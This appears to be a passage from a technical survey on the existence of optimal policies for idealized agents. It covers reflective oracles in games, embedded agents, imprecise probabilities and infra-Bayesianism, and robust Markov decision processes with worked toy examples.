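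Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein construct an oracle in the limit, which the original argument does not do. They search through finite tables, where the kth table answers the first k questions to a precision of 2^(−k). The search backtracks when it finds an inconsistency. Each table has only finitely many possible extensions, so every entry eventually settles.

The oracle also solves the problem of ties. If two actions have values 0.7 and 0.5, the agent can build a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.6 and ask the oracle whether that probability exceeds 1/2. It does, so the agent takes the first action. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle's answer may be random, but then both actions are optimal. **Every environment in the oracle's class therefore has an exactly optimal policy that is computable with the oracle.** This policy may be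 random. Deterministic optimal policies also exist, but they typically can't be computed with the oracle, so randomising helps the agent compute an optimal policy even though it can't increase the policy's value.

With several agents, optimality is circular because each agent's environment includes the other agents, whose policies depend on its own. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) show how to resolve this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They use a procedure that takes programs for the game and for all the other players and constructs a program for an optimal response. By a theorem of Stephen Kleene, a program can obtain its own source code, so each player can run the procedure on the whole list of players' programs, including those that are running the same procedure. This doesn't lead to endless simulation because the players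 query the oracle about one another instead of running one another's programs.

Each resulting policy is optimal given the others, even after histories that never occur, so together they form a subgame perfect equilibrium. In a single round of matching pennies, for example, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. If either player were certain to show heads, the other's best response would make tails the better choice for the first player. In the only equilibrium, both players show heads with probability 1/2, and the oracle produces this behaviour by answering questions about ties at random.

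These players know the game and one another's programs. Learning players face the same difficulty as AIXI. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein give an example from repeated matching pennies. The first player repeats heads, heads, tails and wins 2/3 of the rounds, while the second always plays heads and wins 1/3. The first could win every round by always playing heads. But if each player's prior assigns high probability to receiving reward 0 forever after any deviation, both keep to their patterns, and each acts optimally by its own beliefs.

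One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent repeatedly draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts optimally for it for a while. If all players do this in an unknown computable game, then for every ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. This is consistent with the impossibility of strong asymptotic optimality because the expected shortfall can tend to 0 while the agent keeps exploring, as long as exploration becomes less and less likely at any given time.

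Wyeth and colleagues also say that, for games the players know, the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to the original problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed for repeated games. They supply the missing policy, which belongs to the class and gives every policy in the class at least a fixed share of its probability. Players who expect their opponents to follow this policy, and who respond optimally, eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium.

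### Agents that predict their own actions

All the agents discussed so far treat their own policy as separate from the world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) instead studies agents with beliefs about whole "universes", each of which generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. Such an agent must predict its own behaviour, and its actions can be evidence about the rest of the world.

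Correlations between agents' actions can change which actions are optimal. Suppose an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and mutual cooperation pays 3 while mutual defection pays 1. An ordinary agent treats the copy's action as independent of its own and defects, because defecting pays more whatever the copy does. An agent that knows the copy will act as it does cooperates, because it expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting. Meulemans and colleagues therefore replace Nash equilibrium with *embedded equilibria*, in which each policy is a best response given such correlations.

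These agents have a grain of truth problem too, because a universe that contains them must be among their hypotheses. Reflective oracles solve this problem, but if a program might never halt, the oracle can assign the program's missing probability to the possible outputs arbitrarily, which affects the agent's predictions.

Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle, the *reflective universal inductor*. It answers questions about the predictions of a universal mixture of programs that can consult the same oracle, and it leaves missing probability out of those predictions. They prove that such an oracle exists, again by showing that a self-referential definition has a consistent solution. However, all agents that use it must have the same prior, and each may consult it only a limited number of times per action. The agents can therefore plan optimally only for a fixed number of steps,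 not over an infinite horizon. Reflective oracles allow different priors and an infinite horizon, and Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two kinds of oracle to future work.

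## Choosing against a set of probabilities

The agents discussed so far judge a policy by a single probability distribution over histories, even if that distribution is a mixture of many environments. An agent that lacks the evidence to settle on one distribution can instead keep a set of them and judge each policy by, say, its lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set. If there are finitely many actions and percepts and the utility function is continuous, an optimal policy still exists for any set of environments. However, one may not exist if the environment responds to the agent's policy and not only to its actions.

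### An urn with unknown proportions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the idea with a problem by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. If we draw one marble at random, the probability of red is 1/3, but the probability of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3.

A *credal set* is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, which means that it contains all limits and all mixtures of its members. For the urn, it consists of all distributions that give red a probability of 1/3. Each bet then has a range of expected payoffs:

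| Bet that pays 1 | Lowest expected payoff | Highest expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Blue | 0 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1 |
| Blue or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

*Worst-case choice* selects the option with the highest minimum expected utility across the set. It ranks red above blue, and "blue or yellow" above "red or yellow". Many people in experiments have the same preferences. No single distribution can justify both, because the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite.

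Adding limits and mixtures to a set of distributions doesn't affect worst-case choice. A mixture's expected payoff is an average of its components' expected payoffs, so it can't be below the lowest of them.

With a single distribution, some deterministic policy does at least as well as every randomized one. This can fail when policies are judged by their worst case over a set of distributions. A bet on blue alone or yellow alone has a minimum winning probability of 0, but an agent that flips a fair coin to choose between them wins with probability 1/3, whatever the proportions of blue and yellow. This assumes that the coin is independent of the urn. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory discussed next, avoids such assumptions by considering only deterministic policies. To randomize, an agent must take an action that causes a coin flip, and it then observes the result, which the environment may have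 influenced.

### Laws and their optimal policies

Infra-Bayesianism grew out of a research agenda by Vanessa Kosoy. It concerns agents whose true environment is too complex to be one of their hypotheses. Such an agent can still have a hypothesis, such as "every second observation is 0", that correctly describes part of the environment and leaves the rest open.

In *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, an introductory series of posts, a hypothesis is a *law*: a function Λ that assigns to each policy a credal set over infinite histories. The laws in its existence theorem come from sets of environments. Λ(π) is then the smallest credal set that contains every distribution that π produces in one of those environments. (Treating a semimeasure's missing probability as ignorance is a similar idea, since the missing part could go to any continuation.)

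The worst-case value of a policy is

W(π) = min E_p[u], over all distributions p in Λ(π)

The posts use losses instead of utilities, so the agent minimises its largest expected loss, which is equivalent to maximising W. **If there are finitely many actions and observations, the law comes from a set of environments, and utility is continuous, then some policy maximises W, and the set of all such policies is closed.** The same holds for an agent that has a prior over several laws and maximises the weighted average of their worst-case values.

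As before, the space of policies is compact, so it remains to show that W is continuous. If two policies agree for a long time, they produce similar distributions in every environment. Their credal sets are therefore close in Hausdorff distance, which is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the other set. Because utility is continuous, the policies' worst-case values are also close. The set of optimal policies is closed because the limit of policies with the maximum value also has that value.

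The distance between distributions must give little weight to late differences. Total variation is unsuitable because it would put "press at step 1,000" and "never press" as far apart as possible, even though their histories are identical for the first 999 steps.

This theorem is a special case of an earlier theorem for more general hypotheses. The earlier theorem assumes that the law is continuous, which is always true when the law comes from a set of environments.

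### Pessimists and optimists

We can also derive the result for a set of environments without credal sets. Let V_μ(π) be the value of policy π in environment μ. A pessimist maximises the infimum of V_μ(π) over the set, and an optimist maximises the supremum.

Recall that, for a continuous utility function, the effect of everything after step n shrinks to 0 at a common rate for all histories. For every δ > 0, there is therefore an n such that, if two deterministic policies agree for n steps,

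|V_μ(π) − V_μ(π′)| ≤ δ for every environment μ

The reason is the same as for a single environment, and the same n works for all of them.

The infimum and the supremum over the set therefore change by at most δ. Both are continuous in the policy, so **the pessimist and the optimist both have optimal policies for any set of environments**, even one that isn't closed, convex or countable. By the same bound, an agent that minimises its largest regret, the shortfall from the best policy for the true environment, also has an optimal policy. The result extends to random policies because a single bound for all environments limits how much a small change in action probabilities can affect the first n steps.

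If utility is only upper semicontinuous, as in "never spill the chemical", the pessimist still has an optimal policy. Let policies π₁, π₂, … converge to π. For every μ, the worst-case value of πₖ is at most V_μ(πₖ), and the upper limit of V_μ(πₖ) is at most V_μ(π). The upper limit of the worst-case values is then at most V_μ(π) for every μ, so it is at most the worst-case value of π. This makes worst-case value upper semicontinuous, so some policy maximizes it.

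This argument doesn't work for suprema, and the optimist may have no optimal policy. Suppose the agent considers infinitely many environments possible, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. In environment n, a spill is certain at step n unless the agent presses a button for the first time at that step, which reduces the probability of a spill to 1/n. If the agent first presses at step k, its best case is environment k, where it avoids a spill with probability 1 − 1/k. If it never presses, there is a spill in every environment. As in the button problem, a later first press is always better for the optimist, but never pressing is not, so no policy is optimal. For the pessimist, every policy has a worst-case value of 0, so every policy is optimal.

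Closing the set solves the optimist's problem. As n grows, these environments converge to one in which nothing ever spills. If we add that environment to the set, every policy has a best-case value of 1. In general, the optimist in effect chooses a policy and an environment together. If the set of environments is closed, these pairs form a compact space on which expected utility is upper semicontinuous, so there is a best pair.

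The pessimist needs a closed set only if a worst environment has to exist. Schervish, Seidenfeld, Kadane and Levi give an example in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. An event has a probability above 0.4 and at most 0.75, and the agent chooses between a bet that pays 1 if the event occurs and a sure 0.4. The bet's expected payoff has an infimum of 0.4, which no distribution in the set attains. The two options tie under worst-case choice, so both are optimal, even though the bet has the higher expected payoff under every distribution in the set. Schervish and colleagues note that worst-case choice can't distinguish an open convex set from its closure.

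### A predictor that reads the policy

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains a little money. A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box. The opaque box's contents depend on the agent's policy, whereas an ordinary environment responds only to actions already taken. A law can represent this dependence because it takes the whole policy as its input.

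However, a law of this kind need not be continuous. In an example constructed for illustration, an agent either presses a button or waits at every step. At the first step, a predictor examines the agent's policy. If the policy would first press the button at step n, the predictor pays 1 with probability 1 − 1/n and otherwise nothing. If the policy would never press it, the predictor pays nothing. This payment is the only possible reward. If the policy's choices depend on the payment, the predictor considers what the policy would do without one.

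A policy that first presses at step n is worth 1 − 1/n, so no policy attains the supremum of 1. There are only two actions and two possible rewards, and the only payment comes at the first step, so discounting makes no difference. Utility is continuous, but the assumption that the law is continuous fails. As n grows, the policies "press at step n" converge to "never press" and their probability of payment tends to 1, but the probability of payment under "never press" is 0.

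Infra-Bayesianism excludes this law by requiring continuity in the Hausdorff distance, so very late changes to a policy can have only a small effect on what happens now. For a pessimist with a continuous utility function, half of this condition is enough. Whenever a sequence of policies converges to π, every distribution in Λ(π) must be a limit of distributions in the credal sets of those policies. No bad possibility can then appear only at the limit, so worst-case value is upper semicontinuous. The example violates this half because "certain to be paid nothing" is possible only at the limit.

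An optimist may have no optimal policy even if the predictor's response is continuous in every case the agent considers possible. Suppose the predictor looks only N steps ahead and pays nothing if it finds no press, and the agent doesn't know N. For each N, the predictor's response is continuous because it depends on finitely many steps. The optimist assumes that N is large enough for the predictor to find the press, so pressing at step n again has a best-case value of 1 − 1/n. These values have no maximum, so the optimist has no optimal policy. The pessimist assumes that N = 1, which gives every policy a value of 0, so all its policies are optimal.

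How reasonable the continuity requirement is depends on how the predictor works. The ordinary Newcomb problem meets the requirement because the prediction concerns a single choice. A repeated version also meets it if the predictor considers the agent's next 100 choices, but not if the predictor pays only when the agent would take one box forever. A predictor that simulates the agent must stop after finitely many steps, so it can't distinguish "never press" from a policy that first presses after the simulation ends. For such predictors, the requirement seems justified.

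A predictor that reads the agent's program might also prove that a simple waiting loop never presses the button. No predictor can determine for every program whether it ever presses the button, because that would solve the halting problem. But if the designer's only options are "press at step n", for any n, and "never press", the predictor can recognise them all, and no option is best. The predictor's response may depend on how the program is written as well as on the policy, so this case doesn't fit the model of laws exactly, but it is still a coherent decision problem.

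### Turning predictions into environments

Infra-Bayesianism can often represent a predictor by a set of ordinary environments. Each environment behaves as the predictor would if it had predicted one particular policy. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it receives a huge reward, called *Nirvana*. A pessimistic agent ignores environments where it would reach Nirvana, so it considers only those that predict its policy correctly.

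If Nirvana is worth infinite utility, the button example still has no optimal policy. A departure from the prediction changes utility by an infinite amount however late it happens, so utility isn't continuous and the theorem for sets of environments doesn't apply.

Suppose instead that Nirvana gives a reward of 1 at every step from the departure onwards, with a discount factor of 0.9. Utility is now continuous, so an optimal policy must exist. If the environment wrongly predicts that the agent will never press, it gives no reward at first, and pressing at step n yields 10 × 0.9^(n−1) from Nirvana. For n = 23, this is about 0.985, more than the 0.957 that the agent expects under a correct prediction. For n = 24, it is only 0.886, so the wrong prediction becomes the worst case, and the best policy is to press at step 23. The optimum exists because discounting makes the Nirvana reward for a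 late press too small to rule out a wrong prediction as the worst case.

An agent can't contradict every wrong prediction. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the large sum is there before it chooses. The predictor provides the large sum only if it expects the agent, on seeing it, to leave the small sum behind. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, the agent never sees the large sum and can't show that the prediction was wrong. Nirvana therefore doesn't exclude this environment, and a pessimist expects the large sum to be missing, whatever its policy. A small chance that the predictor makes an error in placing the money solves the problem, because the agent would then sometimes see the large sum. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* reports a theorem that relates optimal policies in the two formulations under a condition called pseudocausality,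 which the perfect transparent predictor violates.

### Other rules for choosing

An agent could also score a credal set by a weighted average of its best and worst expected utilities. Kosoy remarks that the score usually needs to be at least upper semicontinuous for an optimal policy to exist. Best-case, worst-case and weighted-average scores are all continuous, but a score with a strict threshold can fail to be upper semicontinuous. Suppose an agent can choose any worst-case accident risk from 0 to 2%, and its reward is 100 times the risk. If it scores a policy by its reward when the risk is *below* 1%, and by 0 otherwise, no policy is best, because a risk slightly closer to 1% always scores higher. If the limit is "at most 1%", a risk of exactly 1% is best.

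Other rules don't give each option a score. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, compares several of them using a coin that lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.7:

| Option | Gain on heads | Gain on tails | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 |
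| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 |

Worst-case choice selects option 5, and best-case choice selects option 2. An option is *E-admissible* if it is best for at least one probability in the set. Options 1, 2 and 3 are E-admissible, but option 5 is not, because for every probability either option 2 or option 3 is better.

*Maximality* rejects an option only if some single alternative is better for every probability in the set. Option 5 passes because neither option 2 nor option 3 is better for every probability. Option 6 fails because option 1 has a higher expected gain for every probability. A weaker rule, *interval dominance*, rejects an option only if its highest expected gain is below another option's lowest, and here it rejects only option 4.

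Option 5 is maximal only because the agent can't randomise. If the agent could take option 2 with probability 0.2 and option 3 otherwise, its expected gain would be 2.4 whatever the coin's bias, which is more than option 5 gives. Troffaes sees this as a reason to prefer E-admissibility to maximality. The two rules select the same options when the agent can randomise and the set of probabilities is closed, but Schervish and colleagues show that they can differ if the set isn't closed.

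Troffaes also proves that all these rules leave at least one option if the set of gain functions is compact, where the distance between two functions is their largest difference. This applies to policies if we treat the environment as the unknown state and V_μ(π) as the gain. The uniform bound above implies that policies that agree for long enough have nearly the same value in every environment, so the gain functions form a compact set. The argument is even simpler for maximality and E-admissibility, because a policy that is optimal for any one environment in the set satisfies both. It is therefore easy to guarantee that an acceptable policy exists under these rules, but they may accept many policies and give no way to choose among them.

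### Keeping to a worst-case plan

A worst-case agent can turn down a certain gain if it judges its choices separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an example by Adam Elga with two bets on a coin of unknown bias. One loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the other wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Each bet alone has a worst-case value of −10, so an agent that judges them separately refuses both. An agent that chooses a whole policy accepts both and is certain to gain 5.

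New information can also lead an agent to abandon a plan that was optimal at the start. In Ellsberg's urn, suppose a yellow marble pays 1 automatically. If the marble isn't yellow, the agent learns this and must bet on red or blue. At the start, planning to bet on blue is worth 2/3, while planning to bet on red has a worst-case value of 1/3. If the agent then learns that the marble isn't yellow and updates each distribution separately by Bayes' rule, the probability of blue ranges from 0 to 2/3 and that of red from 1/3 to 1. Red now has the better worst case, so the agent switches to it. This can't happen with a single distribution, because a policy that is optimal from the start then remains optimal after every history of positive probability.

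The infra-Bayesian update avoids the reversal by keeping track of the expected value, under each distribution, from the possibilities now ruled out. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) implements it by adding this amount to the value of what remains. If blue has probability b, yellow has probability 2/3 − b. After the agent learns that the marble isn't yellow, betting on blue is still worth b + (2/3 − b) = 2/3. Betting on red is worth 1/3 + (2/3 − b), which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent keeps to its plan.

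Their agent is a proof of concept for problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state. It chooses from a finite list of candidate policies, so a best one always exists. When its set contains only one hypothesis, it behaves exactly like a Bayesian agent.

In one experiment, the agent repeatedly chose between two arms of a slot machine. The first paid 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities could change within these ranges at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 and limits its expected regret to 0.3 per step. A Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can have an expected regret of 0.5 per step. But as Aryal and colleagues acknowledge, a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

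They also tested Newcomb's problem with 1 in the transparent box and 10 or nothing in the opaque one. The optimal choice is to take only the opaque box if the predictor's accuracy is above 0.55, and both boxes if it is below. The agent chose correctly in each case, but it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The prediction probability varies continuously with the agent's probability of taking one box, so this problem has an optimum even without a finite list of policies.

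In another experiment, pessimism kept the infra-Bayesian agent's regret low when most worlds were risky but increased it when most were safe. In risky worlds, the arm that usually paid more could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median cumulative regret of 9.6, the same as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that believed only 1% were risky had a median regret of about 610. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

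## Robust Markov decision processes

In a robust Markov decision process (robust MDP), the agent knows the states, actions and rewards, but knows only that the transition probabilities lie in some set 𝒫. It judges each policy by its worst case over 𝒫. Such sets usually come from data. A hospital, for example, might estimate from its records how often patients move from one condition to another, and let 𝒫 contain all transition probabilities within 0.05 of those estimates.

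It is customary to treat the worst case as the choice of an opponent called nature. The agent picks a policy π, and nature then picks transition probabilities P from 𝒫, which stay fixed for ever. The worst-case value of π is

W(π) = inf R(π, P), over all P in 𝒫

where R(π, P) is the expected discounted reward. There are finitely many states and actions until the last part of this section.

**With discounting, every nonempty set 𝒫 has a policy that maximises W.** Grand-Clément proves this with the argument used for the pessimist in the previous section. How complicated an optimal policy has to be, and whether one policy is optimal from every starting point, depend on 𝒫.

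### Learning what nature chose

In the earlier MDP, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in a start state, moves to a good or a bad state, and returns to the start. It receives a reward of 1 when it leaves the good state. If one action always leads to the good state and the other always leads to the bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which, the set 𝒫 has two members.

The best stationary policy tosses a coin at every visit, which gives a value of about 2.37 for a discount factor of 0.9. An agent with a memory needs to toss the coin only once, because after the first trip it knows which action is good and takes it from then on. This gives a value of about 4.29, so the optimal policy has to depend on the history.

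The advantage disappears if we fill in the set, so that the first action leads to the good state with any probability p from 0 to 1 and the second with probability 1 − p. Nature can then choose p = 0.5, which leaves nothing to learn and makes every policy worth 2.37. Tossing a coin at every visit is now optimal.

This is consistent with the earlier observation that adding mixtures to a set of distributions doesn't affect worst-case choice, because that observation concerned distributions over whole histories. Mixing two such distributions amounts to a single coin toss at the start, whose result the agent can later learn, whereas mixing transition probabilities amounts to a new toss at every step.

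### Rectangular sets

A set 𝒫 is *s-rectangular* if nature's choice of transition probabilities out of one state never restricts its choice in another. It is *sa-rectangular* if nature can also choose separately for each action in a state. The example above is s-rectangular, because only the start state has uncertain transitions. It isn't sa-rectangular, because a single p governs both actions.

**If 𝒫 is compact, convex and s-rectangular, some stationary policy is optimal from every starting distribution. If 𝒫 is compact and sa-rectangular, some stationary deterministic policy is, and 𝒫 need not be convex.** The proof uses a robust version of the Bellman equation:

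v(s) = max over action probabilities, min over nature's choices in s, of E[reward + γ v(next state)]

Discounting guarantees a single solution v*. Because 𝒫 is rectangular, nature's worst choices in the separate states together form one member of 𝒫, so v* is the value that the best stationary policy guarantees. Grand-Clément uses convexity to show that memory can't improve on it. By the minimax theorem, the order of the maximum and the minimum in each state makes no difference. Nature therefore has a single choice P* under which no policy, even one that uses the history, gets more than v*. In the two-member example, no such choice exists until we add p = 0.5.

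If nature chooses for each action separately, its most harmful response to an action doesn't depend on how often the agent takes that action. The agent therefore can't do better by randomising than by taking the action with the best worst case.

With s-rectangular sets, an agent may have to randomize to act optimally. One of Grand-Clément's examples amounts to an agent trying to leave a room by one of two doors, with a discount factor of 0.5. Leaving by the first door is worth 1 in total, and leaving by the second is worth 2. At each attempt, nature picks a probability p that the first door opens, and the second opens with probability 1 − p. An agent that always tries the same door may never get out, so its worst-case value is 0. The best stationary policy tries the first door with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73, and guarantees a value of about 0.85. This optimal probability is irrational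 even though every number in the problem is rational.

### One unknown number in two states

Another of Grand-Clément's examples shows a problem that can arise without rectangularity. Only the first action counts, and the same unknown p, between 0 and 1, affects two states. In state A, the sensible action has an expected reward of 1 − p, and the alternative gives a reward of −1. In state B, the agent can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble with an expected reward of 2p − 1.

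An agent that starts in B should refuse the gamble, because p might be 0. But suppose it starts in A or B with equal probability. If it always refuses the gamble in B, nature chooses p = 1 and the agent gets 0. If it accepts half the time, its expected reward is 1/4 whatever p is, because a higher p lowers its expected reward from A and raises it from B. The best choice in B thus depends on whether the agent might have started in A, so no policy is optimal for both starting distributions, even if it can use the history.

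**Suppose there are at least two states and two actions, and 𝒫 is compact and convex. Grand-Clément shows that if every choice of rewards and discount factor has a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution, then 𝒫 is s-rectangular.** For any 𝒫, one policy can still be optimal from every *known* starting state, because the history records the starting state and the policy can follow the plan for that state.

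One could treat the set as if it were rectangular and let nature choose a separate p in each state. In the example, this lowers the guaranteed reward from 1/4 to 0, because the agent can no longer hedge by using the fact that a single p governs both states. The advantage is that computation can be easier. For general sets, finding the worst case of even one given policy can be NP-hard, while for compact rectangular sets it amounts to solving an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision-maker.

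### Supra decision processes

The infra-Bayesian counterpart of the sa-rectangular model is the *supra-MDP*, which assigns to each state and action a credal set of distributions over the next state. Nature may choose a different distribution from the set at every visit, and its choice may depend on the history, whereas in a robust MDP it chooses once.

With geometric discounting, this extra freedom does not help nature. If the agent follows a stationary policy, nature faces its own MDP, whose actions are the members of the credal sets, and one of nature's optimal policies is stationary. Grand-Clément and colleagues give the equivalence for all compact, convex, s-rectangular sets. A supra-MDP with finitely many states and actions therefore has a stationary, deterministic optimal policy. The general existence theorem for laws gives a weaker result, since it allows the optimal policy to depend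 on the whole history.

The simplification has a drawback here too. If we describe the first example as a supra-MDP, each action leads to the good state with some probability from 0 to 1, and nature can choose 0 for both actions. Every policy then has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent can't use what it learned on the first trip, because nature can choose different probabilities later.

### Discount factors close to 1

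Robust MDPs lose some of these guarantees when the agent cares about the distant future. Grand-Clément and colleagues obtain the following results for the two kinds of rectangular set:

| Set 𝒫 | Average-optimal policy | Blackwell optimal policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| sa-rectangular, compact | Exists, stationary and deterministic | May not exist |
| sa-rectangular, compact and definable | Exists, stationary and deterministic | Exists, stationary and deterministic |
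| s-rectangular, compact and convex | May not exist | May not exist |

The first row is the surprising one, since every ordinary finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy. The counterexample builds on a problem in which nature, rather than the agent, has a reason to delay. The agent starts in a state that pays 0 and has only one action. At each step it leaves with probability α, which nature chooses. On leaving, it goes with probability 1 − α to a bad state that pays −1 for ever, and otherwise to a neutral state that pays 0 for ever. (Nature may also send it to the bad state less often, which makes the set convex but is never to nature's advantage.)

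A smaller α makes the bad state a more likely destination, but if α = 0 the agent never leaves. The long-run average is −(1 − α) for positive α and 0 for α = 0, so its infimum is −1 and nature has no worst choice. With discounting, a small α also postpones the harm, and nature's best compromise is

α = √(1 − γ) / (1 + √(1 − γ))

This is 1/11 for γ = 0.99 and 1/101 for γ = 0.9999.

When the probability of moving to the bad state at each step is plotted against α, nature's options lie on or below the curve α(1 − α). Grand-Clément and colleagues give the agent two actions and, for each, replace the curve with a chain of straight segments whose corners lie on it. The corners are at α = 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and so on for action 1, and at 1/3, 1/5, 1/7 and so on for action 2. Between corners, the chain runs slightly below the curve, so nature can do slightly less harm there. Each action's set of options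 is compact and convex but has infinitely many corners, which get closer together as α approaches 0.

For γ = 0.99, nature would like to use α = 1/11. Action 2 has a corner there, so its value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is about −0.8182. Under action 1, nature must make do with the corner at 1/12, for a scaled value of about −0.8176, so action 1 is better. For γ ≈ 0.9917, nature's ideal is 1/12, and action 2 is better. As γ approaches 1, the ideal α passes through 1/13, 1/14, 1/15 and so on, and the better action changes every time. At each of these discount factors the optimal policy is unique, so **no policy, even one that randomises or uses the history, is optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1.**

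In an ordinary finite MDP, the values of two stationary policies cross only finitely often as γ approaches 1. The same is true of a robust MDP whose uncertainty sets have finitely many corners, because nature's choice stays at one corner once γ is close enough to 1. The counterexample therefore needs an uncertainty set with infinitely many corners.

### What survives, and for which sets

The scaled values of the two actions in the counterexample both tend to −1 as γ approaches 1, so always choosing either one loses almost no scaled value when γ is close to 1. Grand-Clément and colleagues call a policy *ε-Blackwell optimal* if its scaled worst-case value is within ε of the best for all discount factors close enough to 1. They prove that for compact sa-rectangular sets, **one stationary deterministic policy is ε-Blackwell optimal for every ε > 0.** How close γ must be to 1 depends on ε.

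The scaled worst-case value of each stationary policy converges to its worst-case average reward as γ tends to 1. There are only finitely many stationary deterministic policies, and for every γ one of them is optimal. Therefore, for any ε > 0, a stationary deterministic policy with the highest limit has a scaled worst-case value within ε of the best once γ is close enough to 1. Conversely, a stationary deterministic policy has this property only if it is average optimal.

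Restricting the sets to *definable* ones restores exact Blackwell optimality. Roughly, a set is definable if we can construct it from polynomial and exponential equations, possibly with auxiliary variables that we then drop. A definable function of one variable can change direction only finitely often. If 𝒫 is definable, so is the worst-case value of each stationary policy as a function of γ, and so is the difference between two such values. Each difference therefore changes sign only finitely often, and any policy that is optimal once γ is past all of these changes is Blackwell optimal.

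Sets built from the usual measures of distance between probability distributions, such as Kullback–Leibler divergence and Wasserstein distance, are definable, so the counterexample is unlikely to affect anyone who takes an estimate and allows for errors up to a given size. It is harder to say how large the discount factor must be. A bound is known for sets with finitely many corners, but Grand-Clément and colleagues find it too close to 1 to be useful even in very simple problems.

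### When nature chooses only by state

For s-rectangular sets, Blackwell optimality can fail without oscillation. In one example, the agent makes a single decision between two actions, and nature chooses a probability p that affects both. With probability p, the first action gives a reward of 1 now and at every later step, and otherwise it gives nothing. With probability p, the second action gives 1 now and nothing later, and otherwise it gives nothing now and 1 at every later step. For γ ≥ 0.5, the only optimal policy takes the first action with probability 1 − 1/(2γ), which is about 0.444 for γ = 0.9 and 0.495 for γ = 0.99. This probability keeps changing as it approaches 0.5, so no policy stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

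An average-optimal policy may not exist either. Suppose an agent can wait or run at each step. Waiting brings it to safety with probability 1 − p and otherwise changes nothing. Running brings it to safety with probability p and otherwise ends in permanent failure. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step when it is safe and 0 otherwise.

If the agent always waits, nature chooses p = 1 and the agent never reaches safety. If the agent plans to run at step 100, it fails only if 99 waits have changed nothing and the run then goes wrong. This has probability p⁹⁹(1 − p), which is at most about 0.0037 for any p nature chooses. Planning to run later lowers this maximum further, but never running is worthless. As in the button problem, the supremum of the guaranteed average is 1, and no policy attains it.

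Stationary policies do nearly as well in that example, since running with a small probability ε at every step guarantees an average of at least 1 − ε. But in the *Big Match*, a well-known game that Grand-Clément and colleagues recast as a robust MDP, no stationary policy guarantees an average above 0. At each step the agent continues or stops. Continuing gives an expected reward of p, which nature chooses. Stopping gives a reward of 1 at every later step with probability 1 − p, and otherwise a reward of 0 at every later step. A stationary policy either never stops, in which case nature can make the average 0 by choosing p = 0, or is certain to stop eventually, in which case nature can do the same by choosing p = 1.

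The agent can avoid this problem by tossing a fair coin at the first step to decide whether to stop at once or continue forever. The average is then (1 − p)/2 + p/2 = 1/2 for every p. No policy can guarantee more, because every policy averages 1/2 when p = 1/2. The agent only needs to remember whether the first step is over.

This relies on nature being unable to change p. If nature could set p to 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, the same policy would earn nothing. Policies that use the whole history can still guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as desired, so what nature can remember matters a great deal with average reward.

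### A Bellman equation for the average

Wang and Si (2025), in *Bellman Optimality of Average-Reward Robust Markov Decision Processes with a Constant Gain*, ask when a single equation settles such problems. For s-rectangular sets they study

u(s) = sup over action probabilities, inf over nature's choices in s, of E[reward − α + u(next state)]

where α is an average reward that doesn't depend on the starting state. If the equation has a solution, α is the best average that the agent can guarantee against a nature that reacts to the history, and the agent needs only stationary policies to achieve it.

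They give two conditions, either of which guarantees that a solution exists. An MDP is *weakly communicating* if its decision-maker can travel between any two states, apart from states that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. The first condition is that the sets of available choices are compact and nature faces a weakly communicating MDP whenever the agent follows a stationary policy. The second is that the sets are compact and convex, and the agent faces a weakly communicating MDP whatever nature chooses. Both conditions exclude the Big Match and the waiting problem, where the agent can enter either of two states that it can never leave.

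The equation can give the wrong answer if nature must choose once and the agent can use its history. In the example with the good and bad states, the equation gives α = 1/4 when p has two possible values, because tossing a coin at every visit earns 1/2 on every second step. But an agent that remembers the result of its first trip averages 1/2.

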